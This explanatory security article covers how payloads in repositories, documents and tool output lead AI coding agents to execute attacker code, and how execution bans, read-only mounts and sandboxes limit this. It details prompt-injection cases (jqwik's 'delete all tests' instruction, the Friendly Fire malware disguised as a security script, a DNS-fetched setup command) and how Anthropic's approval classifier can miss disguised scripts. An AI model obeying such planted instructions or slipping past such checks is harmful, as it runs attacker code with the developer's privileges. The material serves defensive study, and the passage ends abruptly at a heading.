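# Malicious code in content that AI agents process: how it gets run, and how read-only mounts and no-execution policies contain it

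## Background: from a file the agent reads to a program that runs

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a file reader or a command line, and chooses one action after another until it finishes a task. Programmers use agents to review, repair and write code, and much of the material an agent handles comes from strangers, including downloaded libraries, bug reports, documentation and attached files. Anyone who can write to that material can plant something harmful in it. If what they planted runs as a program on the agent's computer, security engineers call this remote code execution, which means that an attacker runs code of their choosing on a machine where they have no account.

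A person can read a suspicious script in a plain text viewer with practically no danger, but an agent that reads it may then run it, because running commands is a large part of what people use agents for. Three controls are meant to prevent or contain this. The operator can forbid the agent to run what it reads, attach the content so that the agent cannot change it, and confine whatever runs anyway. All three act on ordinary parts of an operating system, which a single task can illustrate.

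### One task, followed through the loop

Suppose a developer downloads a small open-source library, starts a coding agent in the library's folder and types "review this library". The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the external execution system that determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it must stop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the word in the same sense for the company's coding agent. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw differ in their details, but *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a broad architecture that all three share, so a description of one applies reasonably well to the others.

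The harness begins by assembling a prompt, the text the model works on. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex puts there before the developer's message: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the current permissions, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. Claude Code also loads a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds a project's notes for the agent, and can read a similar file called AGENTS.md instead. A downloaded library may well include such a file, in which case a stranger's text is in the prompt before the model's first tool call.

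The model then either writes an answer for the user, which ends the turn, or issues a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." In Bolin's worked example, the model sends Codex a tool call to print the file README.md. The harness runs the command, appends the file's text to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times within one turn, and the prompt grows with each result.

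The tool in that example is a shell, a program that accepts written commands and starts other programs to carry them out. The main fields in the tool's definition are a command, a working folder and a time limit, so a request to print a file has the same form as a request to run one. Even the harmless request to print a file starts a program. When the agent prints README.md, a small trusted utility runs and copies the characters of the stranger's file to the output, using the file only as data.

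As the review continues, the model finds a folder of tests and asks the harness to run them. This is a sensible step. Anthropic gives running the test suite as the first step an agent might take when a user asks it to fix failing tests. But the test suite is part of the library, so the test runner loads and executes files that a stranger wrote. The content under review has become a running program, even though no component has malfunctioned.

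The new program's privileges determine what it can do. A running program is called a process, and on Linux each process carries a user ID that the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks when the process tries to open a file. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs. The developer started the harness, the harness started the shell and the shell started the test runner, so all of them normally carry the developer's ID. The kernel's check does not take into account who wrote the code, so the library's test code can open whatever the developer can, including login keys, saved cloud passwords and unrelated projects.

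This is why the same trick matters more with an agent than with a chatbot. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, point out that an attack on a chatbot produces bad text, which the user can read and reject, whereas an attack on a coding assistant can produce commands with the developer's privileges. The harness is the obvious place to intervene between the model's request and the new process. Plaskett (2026), in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, a paper for the security firm NCC Group, says the harness must stop any dangerous tool call the model emits. It can consult a rule, ask the user or refuse outright.

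### Why the model does not keep instructions and content apart

A model can request dangerous actions because of text it reads. When the developer has asked for a review, an instruction in a file to run a setup script is part of the material under review. A human reviewer would usually see that, but a model may follow the instruction as if the developer had written it. This is called prompt injection. It is usually called indirect prompt injection when the text reaches the model through a document or web page and the attacker never touches the AI system directly.

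The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up as a command to the database behind it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it can never treat the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that nothing equivalent exists inside a language model. The model receives one sequence of tokens (the fragments into which software cuts text) and predicts the next. It processes instructions and data in the same operation, so there is nowhere to add a rule that keeps them separate. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate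 SQL injection.

Developers try to help models tell instructions from information. Harnesses attach a role to each piece of the prompt, and model makers train their models to give some roles more weight than others. In Codex, the order from most to least weight is system, developer, user, assistant. The model is supposed to treat text from a tool, such as the contents of a file, as information and never as instructions.

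Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal representation of text follows these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then took a short conversation about gardening, removed its original tags and labelled all of it as user text. Despite the user tags, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning, with an average probability of 85 percent, against 2 percent for the user role. The probe results also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes found least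 role confusion to 70 percent where they found most.

The gardening case is a single conversation with one small open model, though the researchers report the same pattern in others, and their attack tests stop at the GPT-5 family, which newer models have since replaced. Models also resist some attacks. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake user command in a web page, all but one of the models they tried fell for it in 2 percent of runs or fewer. They attribute this to models having memorised what common attacks look like, and note that human testers still routinely get past models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If that explanation is right, a low failure rate on known attacks is weak evidence of how models will handle new ones. Even if it is wrong, a low failure rate does not guarantee safety, and an attacker who publishes a popular library gets many attempts.

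David C proposes to treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. He thinks that this one, unlike ordinary confused deputies, cannot be repaired, so the designer should assume that an attacker may be able to do anything the model's tools can do, and should put the limits in software that does not depend on the model's judgement. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In the library review, the library's unknown author has no right to run anything on the developer's machine, so the agent should have none either while it reads the library.

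### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker can and cannot do, which gives a fixed standard for judging a defence. Here the attacker controls every file in the library, including file names, hidden folders and any configuration or agent instructions. The attacker also has plenty of time to practise, since anyone can install the same popular agents. But the attacker has no account on the developer's machine, cannot alter the harness, the model or the kernel beforehand, and does not write the request. The developer is honest and wants an honest review.

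*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets the same boundary for its tests of coding agents. It plants misleading material around a task, leaves the user's instruction and the legitimate requirements unchanged, and excludes attacks that come through the user's own message. Besides files, its possible entry points include tool descriptions, stored memory and outside services. A downloaded library can lead the agent to some of those, for instance by naming a server from which to fetch a "required" program.

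Hostile content can also do harm without running code. A planted sentence might persuade the model to praise a defective library or copy something confidential into a web request, and a ban on execution does little against either. The threat model here focuses on code and command execution, so the attacker succeeds when a program or command of their choosing runs. Plaskett has the same focus and mostly leaves data theft aside.

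Plaskett reports that vendors generally hold users responsible if they accept a folder as trustworthy and its configuration then launches a script. That may be a fair way to sort bug reports, but it does not help a developer whose keys have been stolen. A defence that works only for people who read every configuration file is inadequate against this threat.

### The argument for the three controls

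A payload is content that an attacker plants for a program or model to interpret. It may be an instruction to the model, program code, or configuration that names a command. Interpreting a payload means acting on it, as a shell does when it runs a script or a model does when it follows an instruction.

The first control is a no-execution policy, a rule that the agent may read the content but not run it or start programs on it. The rule can range from a request in the prompt to a restriction in the kernel.

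The second control is a read-only mount. Linux arranges all files in a single tree, and mounting a filesystem attaches it to that tree at some folder, as the Linux manual's *mount(8)* explains. The same files can appear at two places in the tree, writable at one and read-only at the other, and the kernel refuses changes made through the read-only one. The Linux manual's *mount(2)* lists separate flags for preventing changes and preventing execution, so a script on a read-only mount may still be runnable.

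The third is a sandbox, a boundary that limits the files, network connections and other processes a program can reach. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine can provide it. A tool can be part of an agent's harness and still run outside its sandbox. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers the built-in shell tool, while tools from external servers have to supply their own protection.

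The reason for combining the three is a simple argument, with the conclusion that no attacker can get their code to run through an agent that can neither run nor alter what it reads. It has four premises, the last of which covers the case where the conclusion turns out to be false:

1. A payload does nothing until some program or model interprets it.
2. A no-execution policy ensures that nothing the agent can reach runs the payload.
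3. A read-only mount ensures that the agent leaves nothing in the content that runs later.
4. If the policy or the mount fails, a sandbox limits the damage.

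## Payloads in documents and repositories: instructions, code and configuration

A payload does nothing until some program or model interprets it. Defenders can use this fact only if they know what the interpreters are and what starts them, and a developer's machine has more interpreters than most people would guess. Sorting payloads by what interprets them is more useful than sorting them by file type, because one file can hold material for several interpreters.

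### Three kinds of payload

An instruction is text that the model interprets, and it does not have to look like an attack. Liu and colleagues describe planted files that contain no program code, only a neutral sentence asking the assistant to carry out some task "for debugging purposes" before it starts work. They tested 314 payloads on the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In each test they put a payload in a file of coding rules, gave the assistant an ordinary programming task and recorded the commands it executed. Success rates ranged from 41 to 84 percent. The tests date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current products, but they show that text alone can get an assistant to run commands for an attacker.

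An instruction can also be much vaguer than a program. One payload contained a request for cloud credentials. The assistant first searched the whole disk, found this inefficient and narrowed the search to the developer's home folder. Someone writing ordinary malware would have had to plan for that change.

Code is material that a processor or language runtime executes. A compiled program consists of machine instructions for the processor, while a Python script needs the Python runtime. Code can take effect without persuading anyone, but only if something starts it.

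Configuration is data that can cause the tool reading it to run a command. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) gives two examples, both from projects that the user had already marked as trusted. In Codex, a project's settings can define a local tool server, a program that offers the model extra tools. Codex starts that program when the developer opens the project, even if the model never uses it. In Claude Code, a project's settings can change the list of folders the system searches for programs. Claude Code automatically runs Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to files, at startup, so an altered list can make it run the repository's substitute for Git instead.

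The Claude Code example is harder to spot by eye because the altered setting contains no command. It changes which program runs under a familiar name. Many other settings have similar effects on particular runtimes, and Datadog Security Labs conclude that a list of forbidden variable names will always be incomplete.

Attackers often combine these kinds of payload. The AI Now Institute demonstrated this in 2026 on a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up geographical coordinates. The researchers added a script, a malicious compiled program for it to launch, and a few lines in the README recommending the script for security checks. They also added the source code of a harmless program with a matching name, so that the malicious one would appear to be compiled from it. Nothing in geopy called any of these files. When the researchers asked Claude Code and Codex for a security test, with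 automatic approval of commands switched on, the agents ran the malicious program. The README text was an instruction, and the script and compiled program were code. The harmless source code was there only to affect the model's judgement and never had to run.

The same mixture appears outside the laboratory. Liu and colleagues cite the security firm Snyk's scan of 3,984 agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that users download to teach an agent a task. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91 percent combined prompt injection with traditional malware.

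### Payloads and parser exploits

An attacker can also build a file that exploits a bug in the program that opens it. The bug is often in the parser, the part of the program that turns a file's bytes into something usable, such as a picture or a page. If a parser copies image data into a fixed area of memory without checking that the data fits, an oversized image overwrites whatever lies next to that area. In a memory-corruption exploit, the attacker builds the image so that this overwriting makes the program execute instructions the attacker supplied. Attackers were already using a bug of this sort in libwebp, a library that decodes images for many browsers, when Google released a fix in 2023.

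An exploit of this kind stops working once developers fix the parser bug it depends on. Most of the payloads in this section use features as designed, such as a build file's ability to run commands or an office macro's ability to automate work, so they still work on a fully updated machine.

Some cases involve both a bug and an intended feature. Liu and colleagues list a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's configuration file start code before the developer was asked whether to trust the folder. The bug was in the timing, and the file itself was ordinary configuration. Fixing such a bug ensures that the developer is asked first, but configuration files can still start code afterwards. Both of Datadog Security Labs' examples work after the developer has answered yes.

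Reading a file is not always safe, because the program that parses it may be exploitable. Printing a text file involves very little parsing, but an agent that looks at an image or extracts text from a PDF runs a complicated parser on untrusted data. A malicious file can attack that parser directly, and a rule against running the file would not help. Most attackers don't have a working exploit of this kind, though, and those who can publish a library usually have easier options.

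### Common carriers

The table lists formats that a developer or agent is likely to meet. The last column gives the action that triggers the payload, which in every row is a routine part of people's work.

| Carrier | Kind of payload | What interprets it | Ordinary action that sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| README or notes for agents | Instruction | The model | Reading the file, or starting an agent that loads it |
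| Notebook (text, code and results in one file) | Code | A language runtime, often Python | Running the cells |
| Office document with macros | Code | The macro interpreter in the office program | Opening the document and allowing macros |
| Serialised Python object, including some AI model files | Code | Python's loading routine | Loading the object or model |
| LaTeX document | Code | The typesetting program and a shell | Compiling with shell access switched on |
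| Archive | Any | Whatever program later uses the extracted files | Extracting the archive, then working in the folder |
| Makefile | Configuration containing shell code | The build tool `make` and a shell | Building the project |
| Package install script | Configuration or code | The package manager | Installing the package, if the manager permits scripts |
| Test-discovery file | Code | The test runner | Running the tests, or only listing them |
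| Git configuration | Configuration | Git | An ordinary Git command |
| Editor task | Configuration | The code editor | Opening a trusted folder |
| Development-container settings | Configuration | The editor or container tool | Creating or starting the container |

Some files could be classed as either code or configuration. A Makefile, for example, lists things to build, but each entry can contain shell commands. The last two columns matter more to a defender than which label a file gets.

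Several of these formats now have safer defaults. Microsoft Office blocks macros in files from the internet unless the user unblocks them. LaTeX installations normally let a document start only a few approved programs, and full shell access requires an explicit option. These defaults help most when the user doesn't need the restricted feature, and less when an agent is trying to compile a document that keeps failing. The agent may find the option it needs by searching, and planted text in the document can recommend it.

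An archive is unusual because extracting it only writes files, so the danger depends on what those files are and where they go. A poorly written extraction program may let an archive place a file outside the chosen folder, where another program loads its settings. Even a well-written one will unpack hidden folders, including a repository's Git configuration, which an ordinary Git clone doesn't copy.

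Attackers have already used editor tasks in real attacks. Datadog Security Labs recounts Contagious Interview, a campaign described by Microsoft in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust a project. The editor, Visual Studio Code, then ran a task that the project defined. The developers had no reason to expect that opening a folder would run a program.

### Files that are harmless to read and dangerous to load

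"Opening" a file can mean copying its characters to the screen or into a prompt, or loading it in a program that interprets its format and may act on its contents. For example, loading a file saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can run code that would not run if the file's characters were only displayed.

A Python pickle file saves a complicated object, such as a trained AI model, as a series of operations that rebuild it. One type of operation calls a named function with arguments taken from the file, and the standard loader lets it call any function that Python can import. The designers included this operation so that programmers could specify how to rebuild unusual objects. An attacker can use it to start a shell. Loading a pickle file therefore amounts to running a small program, even if the user only wants to inspect its contents.

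Printing a model file's bytes does not run any code in them, but the output is nearly unreadable, so an agent that wants to find out what the file contains has a good reason to load it. The safetensors format is a safer alternative because it stores only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, are also safer because they refuse most function calls by default when loading a file. However, an older script or a different library may still use the standard loader.

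Other loading steps are easier to mistake for reading. The Python test runner pytest imports test files to list the tests in them, and importing a Python file executes it. Some build tools have a "dry run" mode that is supposed to show what would happen, but they evaluate parts of the build file to work that out. Someone who permits an agent to "inspect but not run" a repository could reasonably think that listing the tests is allowed. Premise 1 still holds in these cases, but you can't tell from a command's name whether it interprets the file.

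### The jqwik instruction

jqwik is a library for testing Java programs. On 25 May 2026 its maintainer, Johannes Link, released version 1.10.0, which printed an extra sentence whenever someone ran the tests. Link meant it for AI coding agents, and it was an order to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code.

*Protestware for coding agents* (2026) reports that most people missed the sentence because the library then printed a control sequence that makes a terminal erase the current line. A person watching the tests in a terminal saw nothing unusual, but a log file or an agent's tool output kept the raw characters, including the sentence. Two days after the release, a user noticed the sentence following an automatic update, decompiled the library and filed a complaint. Link, who regards generative AI as unethical, called the sentence "openly communicated resistance".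 According to Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026), the release notes did not mention it at first, and he added a disclosure after the complaints.

The Java runtime executed a print statement and the terminal processed the erase sequence, but neither action could delete a test. Only a model that followed the printed sentence could do that, so the payload was an instruction, even though compiled code delivered it.

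Security scanners look for signs such as network connections, file changes and disguised strings, and a command to print 68 bytes of plain text has none of these. The package also passes checks on its origin, because the legitimate maintainer published it through his normal process. Snyk adds that the case does not fit neatly into the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, since the maintainer did it on purpose and jqwik had no defect to repair.

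It is unclear how much damage the line did. Snyk reports that Claude Code flagged it on the first test run, refused to act and traced it to the library, and judges that the injection mostly failed. The AI Now Institute agrees about Claude Code but writes that other agents did not stop it. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, a Romanian article relaying reporting by The Register, says that several agents deleted files. These accounts are all second-hand, so the safest reading is that a crude, destructive order failed against at least one leading agent and may have worked on others.

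The case also shows that a search of the repository can miss text that later reaches the agent. A project that uses jqwik contains the library's name and version number, but the sentence isn't in any of the project's own files. It reaches the agent only when the tests run or when someone gives the agent a log. Error messages, deprecation warnings and package descriptions from a registry can carry text to an agent in the same way. File names can too, as Liu and colleagues note of a flaw in the coding assistant Windsurf, which put them into the model's prompt.

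Link soon replaced the deletion order. According to the jqwik user guide, every test run in version 1.10.1 prints a line that forbids AI agents to use the library and tells them to ignore all results from jqwik tests. The line is now visible to people by default. The new instruction is much less destructive, but an agent that obeys it will misinform its user about the project's tests.

### Payloads fetched at run time

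Some payloads are not in the content at all, unlike jqwik's, which was in a published package that anyone could inspect. An install script can download a program and run it, and the server can supply a harmless file on the day of the review and a malicious one a week later.

Premise 1 still holds in this case, because the content must contain a pointer to the missing part, and that pointer is itself an instruction, a piece of code or a configuration entry. The download does not begin until something interprets the pointer. But even a thorough inspection of the files can no longer establish what will run.

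A pointer to a local file creates a similar problem. Codex asks the user to review each hook, a command that the harness runs at a set moment such as the start of a session. It stores a fingerprint of the hook's definition and asks again if the definition changes. Datadog Security Labs points out that the fingerprint does not cover the scripts the definition refers to, so an attacker can change one of those scripts without triggering another review.

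### What can act on an agent that only reads

If an agent's only tool returns the characters of a file, code in the files it reads cannot run, barring an unlikely parser exploit, because nothing executes it. The agent reads the install scripts and pickle files in the library only as text.

Configuration cannot act on an agent that only reads either, provided that the harness doesn't run code. In Datadog Security Labs' tests, the project's code ran before the developer had typed a request, so the harness could start an attacker's program even if the model had no means of running anything. Saying that an agent "only reads" is therefore a claim about the model, the harness and every tool it calls.

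Operators cannot block instructions this way, because a model has no separate step for loading them. The model may well decline to follow what it reads, as Claude Code did with jqwik, but that depends on how it judges wording the attacker chose.

Even when an agent has no other tools, an attacker can still target its report. For example, an agent that reads a test log from jqwik 1.10.1 might leave the results out of its report. Playtech describes a more hostile version in files connected with Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading worm. The files contain comments that resemble requests for dangerous information. These comments do not affect the program and are meant to make an AI reviewer refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious part.

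Asking the model whether the material is clean does not solve this. The AI Now Institute asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether its altered copy of geopy was clean, and neither model found the planted text. The test was small, the text was written to escape notice, and the researchers acknowledge that results vary with the model and the wording of the question. But an attacker can run the same test and revise the text until the model misses it.

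An agent with more tools can do more harm when it follows a malicious instruction. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could succeed even without direct access to a terminal, because the assistant wrote malicious calls into source files that developers would later run in their normal work. An agent that is barred from executing code but allowed to write files can therefore still plant code for a developer to run.

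## When the agent decides to run the payload

The most direct way for a payload to start is chosen execution, in which the model decides to issue the command that runs it. In automatic execution, the harness or another tool loads the payload without any decision by the model. Three demonstrations from 2025 and 2026 got agents to choose to run a harmful command, and each made the command look more like a normal part of the user's task than the last.

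### A web page with instructions to install a program

*ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a test of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The user asked the agent only to visit a web page, which contained instructions to download a program and run it. OpenHands did both, and the program connected to a server from which the tester could control the machine. The tester had written the page for an earlier attack on an Anthropic agent and changed only the program.

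A second page used ClickFix, a trick criminals developed to persuade human visitors to paste a command into a terminal. OpenHands copied the command and pasted it into its terminal tool on the first try. The tester reported the problem privately in March 2025. The maintainers acknowledged the report but didn't answer later messages, and the tester published the problem that August. In the post, the tester suggested that OpenHands ask the user before running commands, among other changes.

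This attack is now mostly of historical interest. It relied on a plain instruction in a web page, and Ye and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested rarely follow such instructions. The instruction was also unrelated to the task. An agent that has to look at a page has no reason to install a program, so even a simple comparison of the user's request with the agent's command could have caught the attack.

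### A setup error with a suggested fix

That comparison is much less useful when the user has asked for something that requires running code. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, a post for the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, built a small project that looked like a deployment tool and asked Claude Code to get it running. The attack had three parts:

1. The setup notes listed some packages to install and an initialisation command to run afterwards.
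2. The program refused to work before initialisation. Anyone who tried it got an error message that named the missing command.
3. The initialisation command started a script that fetched a line of text from the internet's domain name system (DNS) and ran it as a command. DNS mainly translates names into network addresses, but the owner of a domain can also store free text there.

Claude Code installed the packages, tried the program, got the error and ran the suggested command. The text in the DNS record then opened a connection to the attacker's server, which gave the attacker an interactive shell with the developer's privileges. Two lines of output on the developer's screen reported that the platform was initialising and the environment was ready.

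Hall and Engelbrecht write of Claude Code, "It decided to fix an error." The model chose the command without knowing what it would do. Recovering from errors is one of the main things people want from a coding agent, so an agent that stopped at every error message would be safer here but not much use for setting up projects.

The post also claims that the repository contained no malicious code, which slightly overstates how well the attack was hidden. The script in the repository would run any text that a remote record returned, and a careful reviewer who opened it would have had good reason to stop. Only the final command was missing from the repository, as with any payload fetched at run time.

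Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. Showing the scripts is feasible, but a preview of the fetched text would be reliable only if the harness saved the text and ran that copy, because the attacker can edit the DNS record at any time.

The post does not give a model version, permission mode or number of runs, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. Since the developer had asked for a running project, a person following the same notes by hand would have run the payload too.

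### Friendly Fire: malware presented as a security check

The AI Now Institute's altered copy of geopy, which the researchers call Friendly Fire, targets people who are trying to be careful. In July 2026 they reported testing it on Claude Code in auto mode with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8) and on Codex in auto-review mode with GPT-5.5. In both modes, a model decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. The researchers gave the agents a prompt that began "Perform security testing on" and ended with the library's location. They left the other settings at their defaults and added no plug-ins.

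The README recommended running a script, `security.sh`, as a routine step before submitting changes. The script launched the malware and also referred to three well-known code-checking tools. The researchers avoided a direct order to run the malware because they expected the models' safeguards to flag one.

They also expected the agent to inspect the program, because they had seen Claude Code disassemble unfamiliar programs (translate their machine instructions into a readable form) before running them. So in addition to giving the decoy source code a matching name, they copied some of its text into the malicious program, so that an agent comparing the two files would find matching phrases. In some runs, the agents skipped the script and started the program directly.

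In some runs Sonnet 5 recognised that the two files were not part of the official geopy project, and in others Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match its supposed source, but the models ran the program anyway. A security review should find a mismatch like this, and a human reviewer who found it would probably not go on to run the program. Because the failure was in how the models acted on the evidence, a better disassembler or a longer inspection would not have fixed it.

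The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and did not have to change it for the other models. Variants that put the text in CLAUDE.md or the equivalent file for Codex also worked.

The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they published no success rate. They stopped once the program had run and did not try to escape from a sandbox, although they argue that sandboxes are not enough. They describe the task as merely reviewing the code, but the prompt gave the agents some licence to run it, since security testing can reasonably include running a project's own checks. An instruction to read the code and run nothing would have been a harder test for the attack.

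The researchers conclude that no agent able to run arbitrary code should process untrusted data. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that a model update cannot fix the weakness but disputes that the weakness undermines defensive uses of AI. He blames a setup in which one process handles untrusted data, can run commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a guardrail.

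### Did the Codex payload run inside the sandbox?

The consequences of Friendly Fire depend heavily on where the program ran. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system sandboxes Codex's commands, which by default have no network access and can write only to the current workspace. In the usual preset, Codex automatically runs commands in the working folder within those limits.

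OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the main agent works inside that sandbox and requests approval when it needs to cross the boundary. Auto-review applies only to these requests, which a separate reviewer agent decides in place of a person. The mode does not itself enable network access or add writable folders.

The AI Now Institute does not report whether Codex asked for wider permissions to run `security.sh`. If it did, the reviewer agent must have approved the request, and the malware ran outside the normal limits. If Codex ran the script as an ordinary command, the malware ran inside the sandbox and the reviewer never assessed it. The researchers write that the payload ran on the host system, but that would be true in either case, because a sandboxed process also runs on the host.

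The first possibility seems more likely, since running a script in the working folder normally needs no special permission. If so, Friendly Fire shows that Codex can choose to run an attacker's program, but it is not evidence that auto-review misjudged the program or that the program could reach the developer's wider system.

For Claude Code, by contrast, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents the built-in sandbox and auto mode as separate options, and the researchers do not mention turning the sandbox on. Their program therefore probably had the developer's ordinary privileges, subject to any limits the test machine imposed.

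### How the approval classifiers decide

Auto mode exists because people get tired of approving commands. Anthropic found that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, or 97 percent in a later count. Many also write rules that skip the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 43 percent of active command-line users had rules that let the agent run any program through an interpreter such as Python. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". Such rules approve the interpreter regardless of which file it runs.

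In auto mode, Claude Code first allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file readers, and actions that match the user's rules, though it ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. It then allows edits to files inside the project. Almost everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action.

The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it considers the same material again with written reasoning, which clears many false alarms. One of its more than twenty default rules about what to block covers running code cloned from external repositories, but by default it also treats the repository the user is working in as trusted. A downloaded library that the user has opened as a project could plausibly fit either description.

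Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and it withholds tool results so that an instruction hidden in a file cannot influence the classifier directly. A separate probe scans tool results before they reach the main agent and adds a warning if they look like prompt injection.

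This design works well when the danger is visible in the command. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing instructions for the agent to send the project's secret settings to an outside address. The classifier never receives the file, but it receives the agent's command to send the secrets and can detect that the user never asked for that.

The reviewer agent in Codex has a narrower job. It judges only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it does not review commands that stay inside. OpenAI says the agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact of the action.

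### Why the text of a command is not enough

The text of a command often names a program without showing what it will do. In Friendly Fire, the relevant input to Claude Code's classifier would have been a request for security testing and a command to run a script named `security.sh`, which fit the request. The evidence against the command was in the script, the compiled program and the official list of geopy's files, none of which appears in the command.

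Anthropic's instructions to the classifier do cover disguised commands. If the agent writes a harmful script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge the script's contents. It has those contents because the tool calls it receives include the agent's request to write the file. But when a script comes with the repository, the agent gets its contents by reading the file, and the harness removes the results of reads before calling the classifier. This explanation is an inference from Anthropic's description of the design, since the AI Now Institute did not publish the classifier's decisions.

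Giving the classifier the files would help in some cases, but it would also let an attacker put messages to the classifier in them. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent does more than the user authorised. It is also unclear how far the classifier should read. In the 0DIN case, the command led to a Python package, which led to a shell script, which led to a record on somebody else's server. The main agent in Friendly Fire did read on from the script to the program, but it found the decoy there.

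A human approver faces the same problem, since the prompt usually shows only the command. People often miss even obvious dangers. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers might be more careful in real work. But the experiment used commands whose danger was visible in the displayed text, so we can't infer from the 89 percent figure how well the classifier handles an innocent-looking script.

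The classifier's other error rates have the same limitation. In the original evaluation, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. None of these test sets was designed to measure how often the classifier permits disguised programs from a repository.

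Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. The attacks reached the agents through browser tools and aimed at harms such as data theft and fraud. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode. Without auto mode, an average of 0.09 percent succeeded against the Claude models, so the result mostly reflects the models and provides little evidence about the classifier.

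### How the user's request changes the risk

Several teams have measured how often agents run planted code from repositories. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attacker's aim fixed and varied the innocent user's request. In 20 real repositories, they planted code that would send a secret to a stand-in server, and they counted an attack as successful only if the server received the secret. The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, about 480 for each of four tasks. The agent could take any action without approval.

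The attack succeeded in 45.5 percent of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9 percent when the user asked it to install and build the project, 14.8 percent when the task was adding a feature, and 8.6 percent when it was fixing a bug. The difference between running tests and building the project is hard to interpret, because the researchers planted the code in test files for the test task and in configuration files for the build task. They also used test files for the feature and bug tasks, so the location of the payload does not explain why those rates were so much lower than the rate for running tests. Agents that are fixing something run a smaller part of the project and are less likely to reach the payload.

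Agents also rarely warned the user when they ran the tests. In the two tasks where the attack succeeded most often, they raised an alert in 8.2 percent of test runs and 30.9 percent of installations. Even when the agent had read the planted code, the attack succeeded in 51.3 percent of test runs and 26.4 percent of installations. The researchers suggest that agents treat configuration as something to audit before installing, but treat test files as something they have to get working.

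The wording of the request mattered less. The researchers collected prompts that people had posted on social media, grouped them by style and rewrote each task in three of the styles. Very short, indirect requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29 percent compared with the standard wording (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 49 percent). In one matched pair, the agent given the standard prompt made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands, one of which reached the payload. With the terse prompt, it made 37 calls, ran two test commands and stopped before reaching the payload. This suggests that the terse request helped because the agent ran fewer commands, not because it was more likely to detect the attack, so users can't expect much protection from writing worse prompts.

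Zhu and colleagues also gave some agents explicit security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. The rules led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the payload had run. Noticing a mismatch did not reliably prevent execution in the Friendly Fire runs either.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the open-source agent OpenCode, and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Running tests was the riskiest task in every combination. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant.

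### Placing the payload where the agent will go

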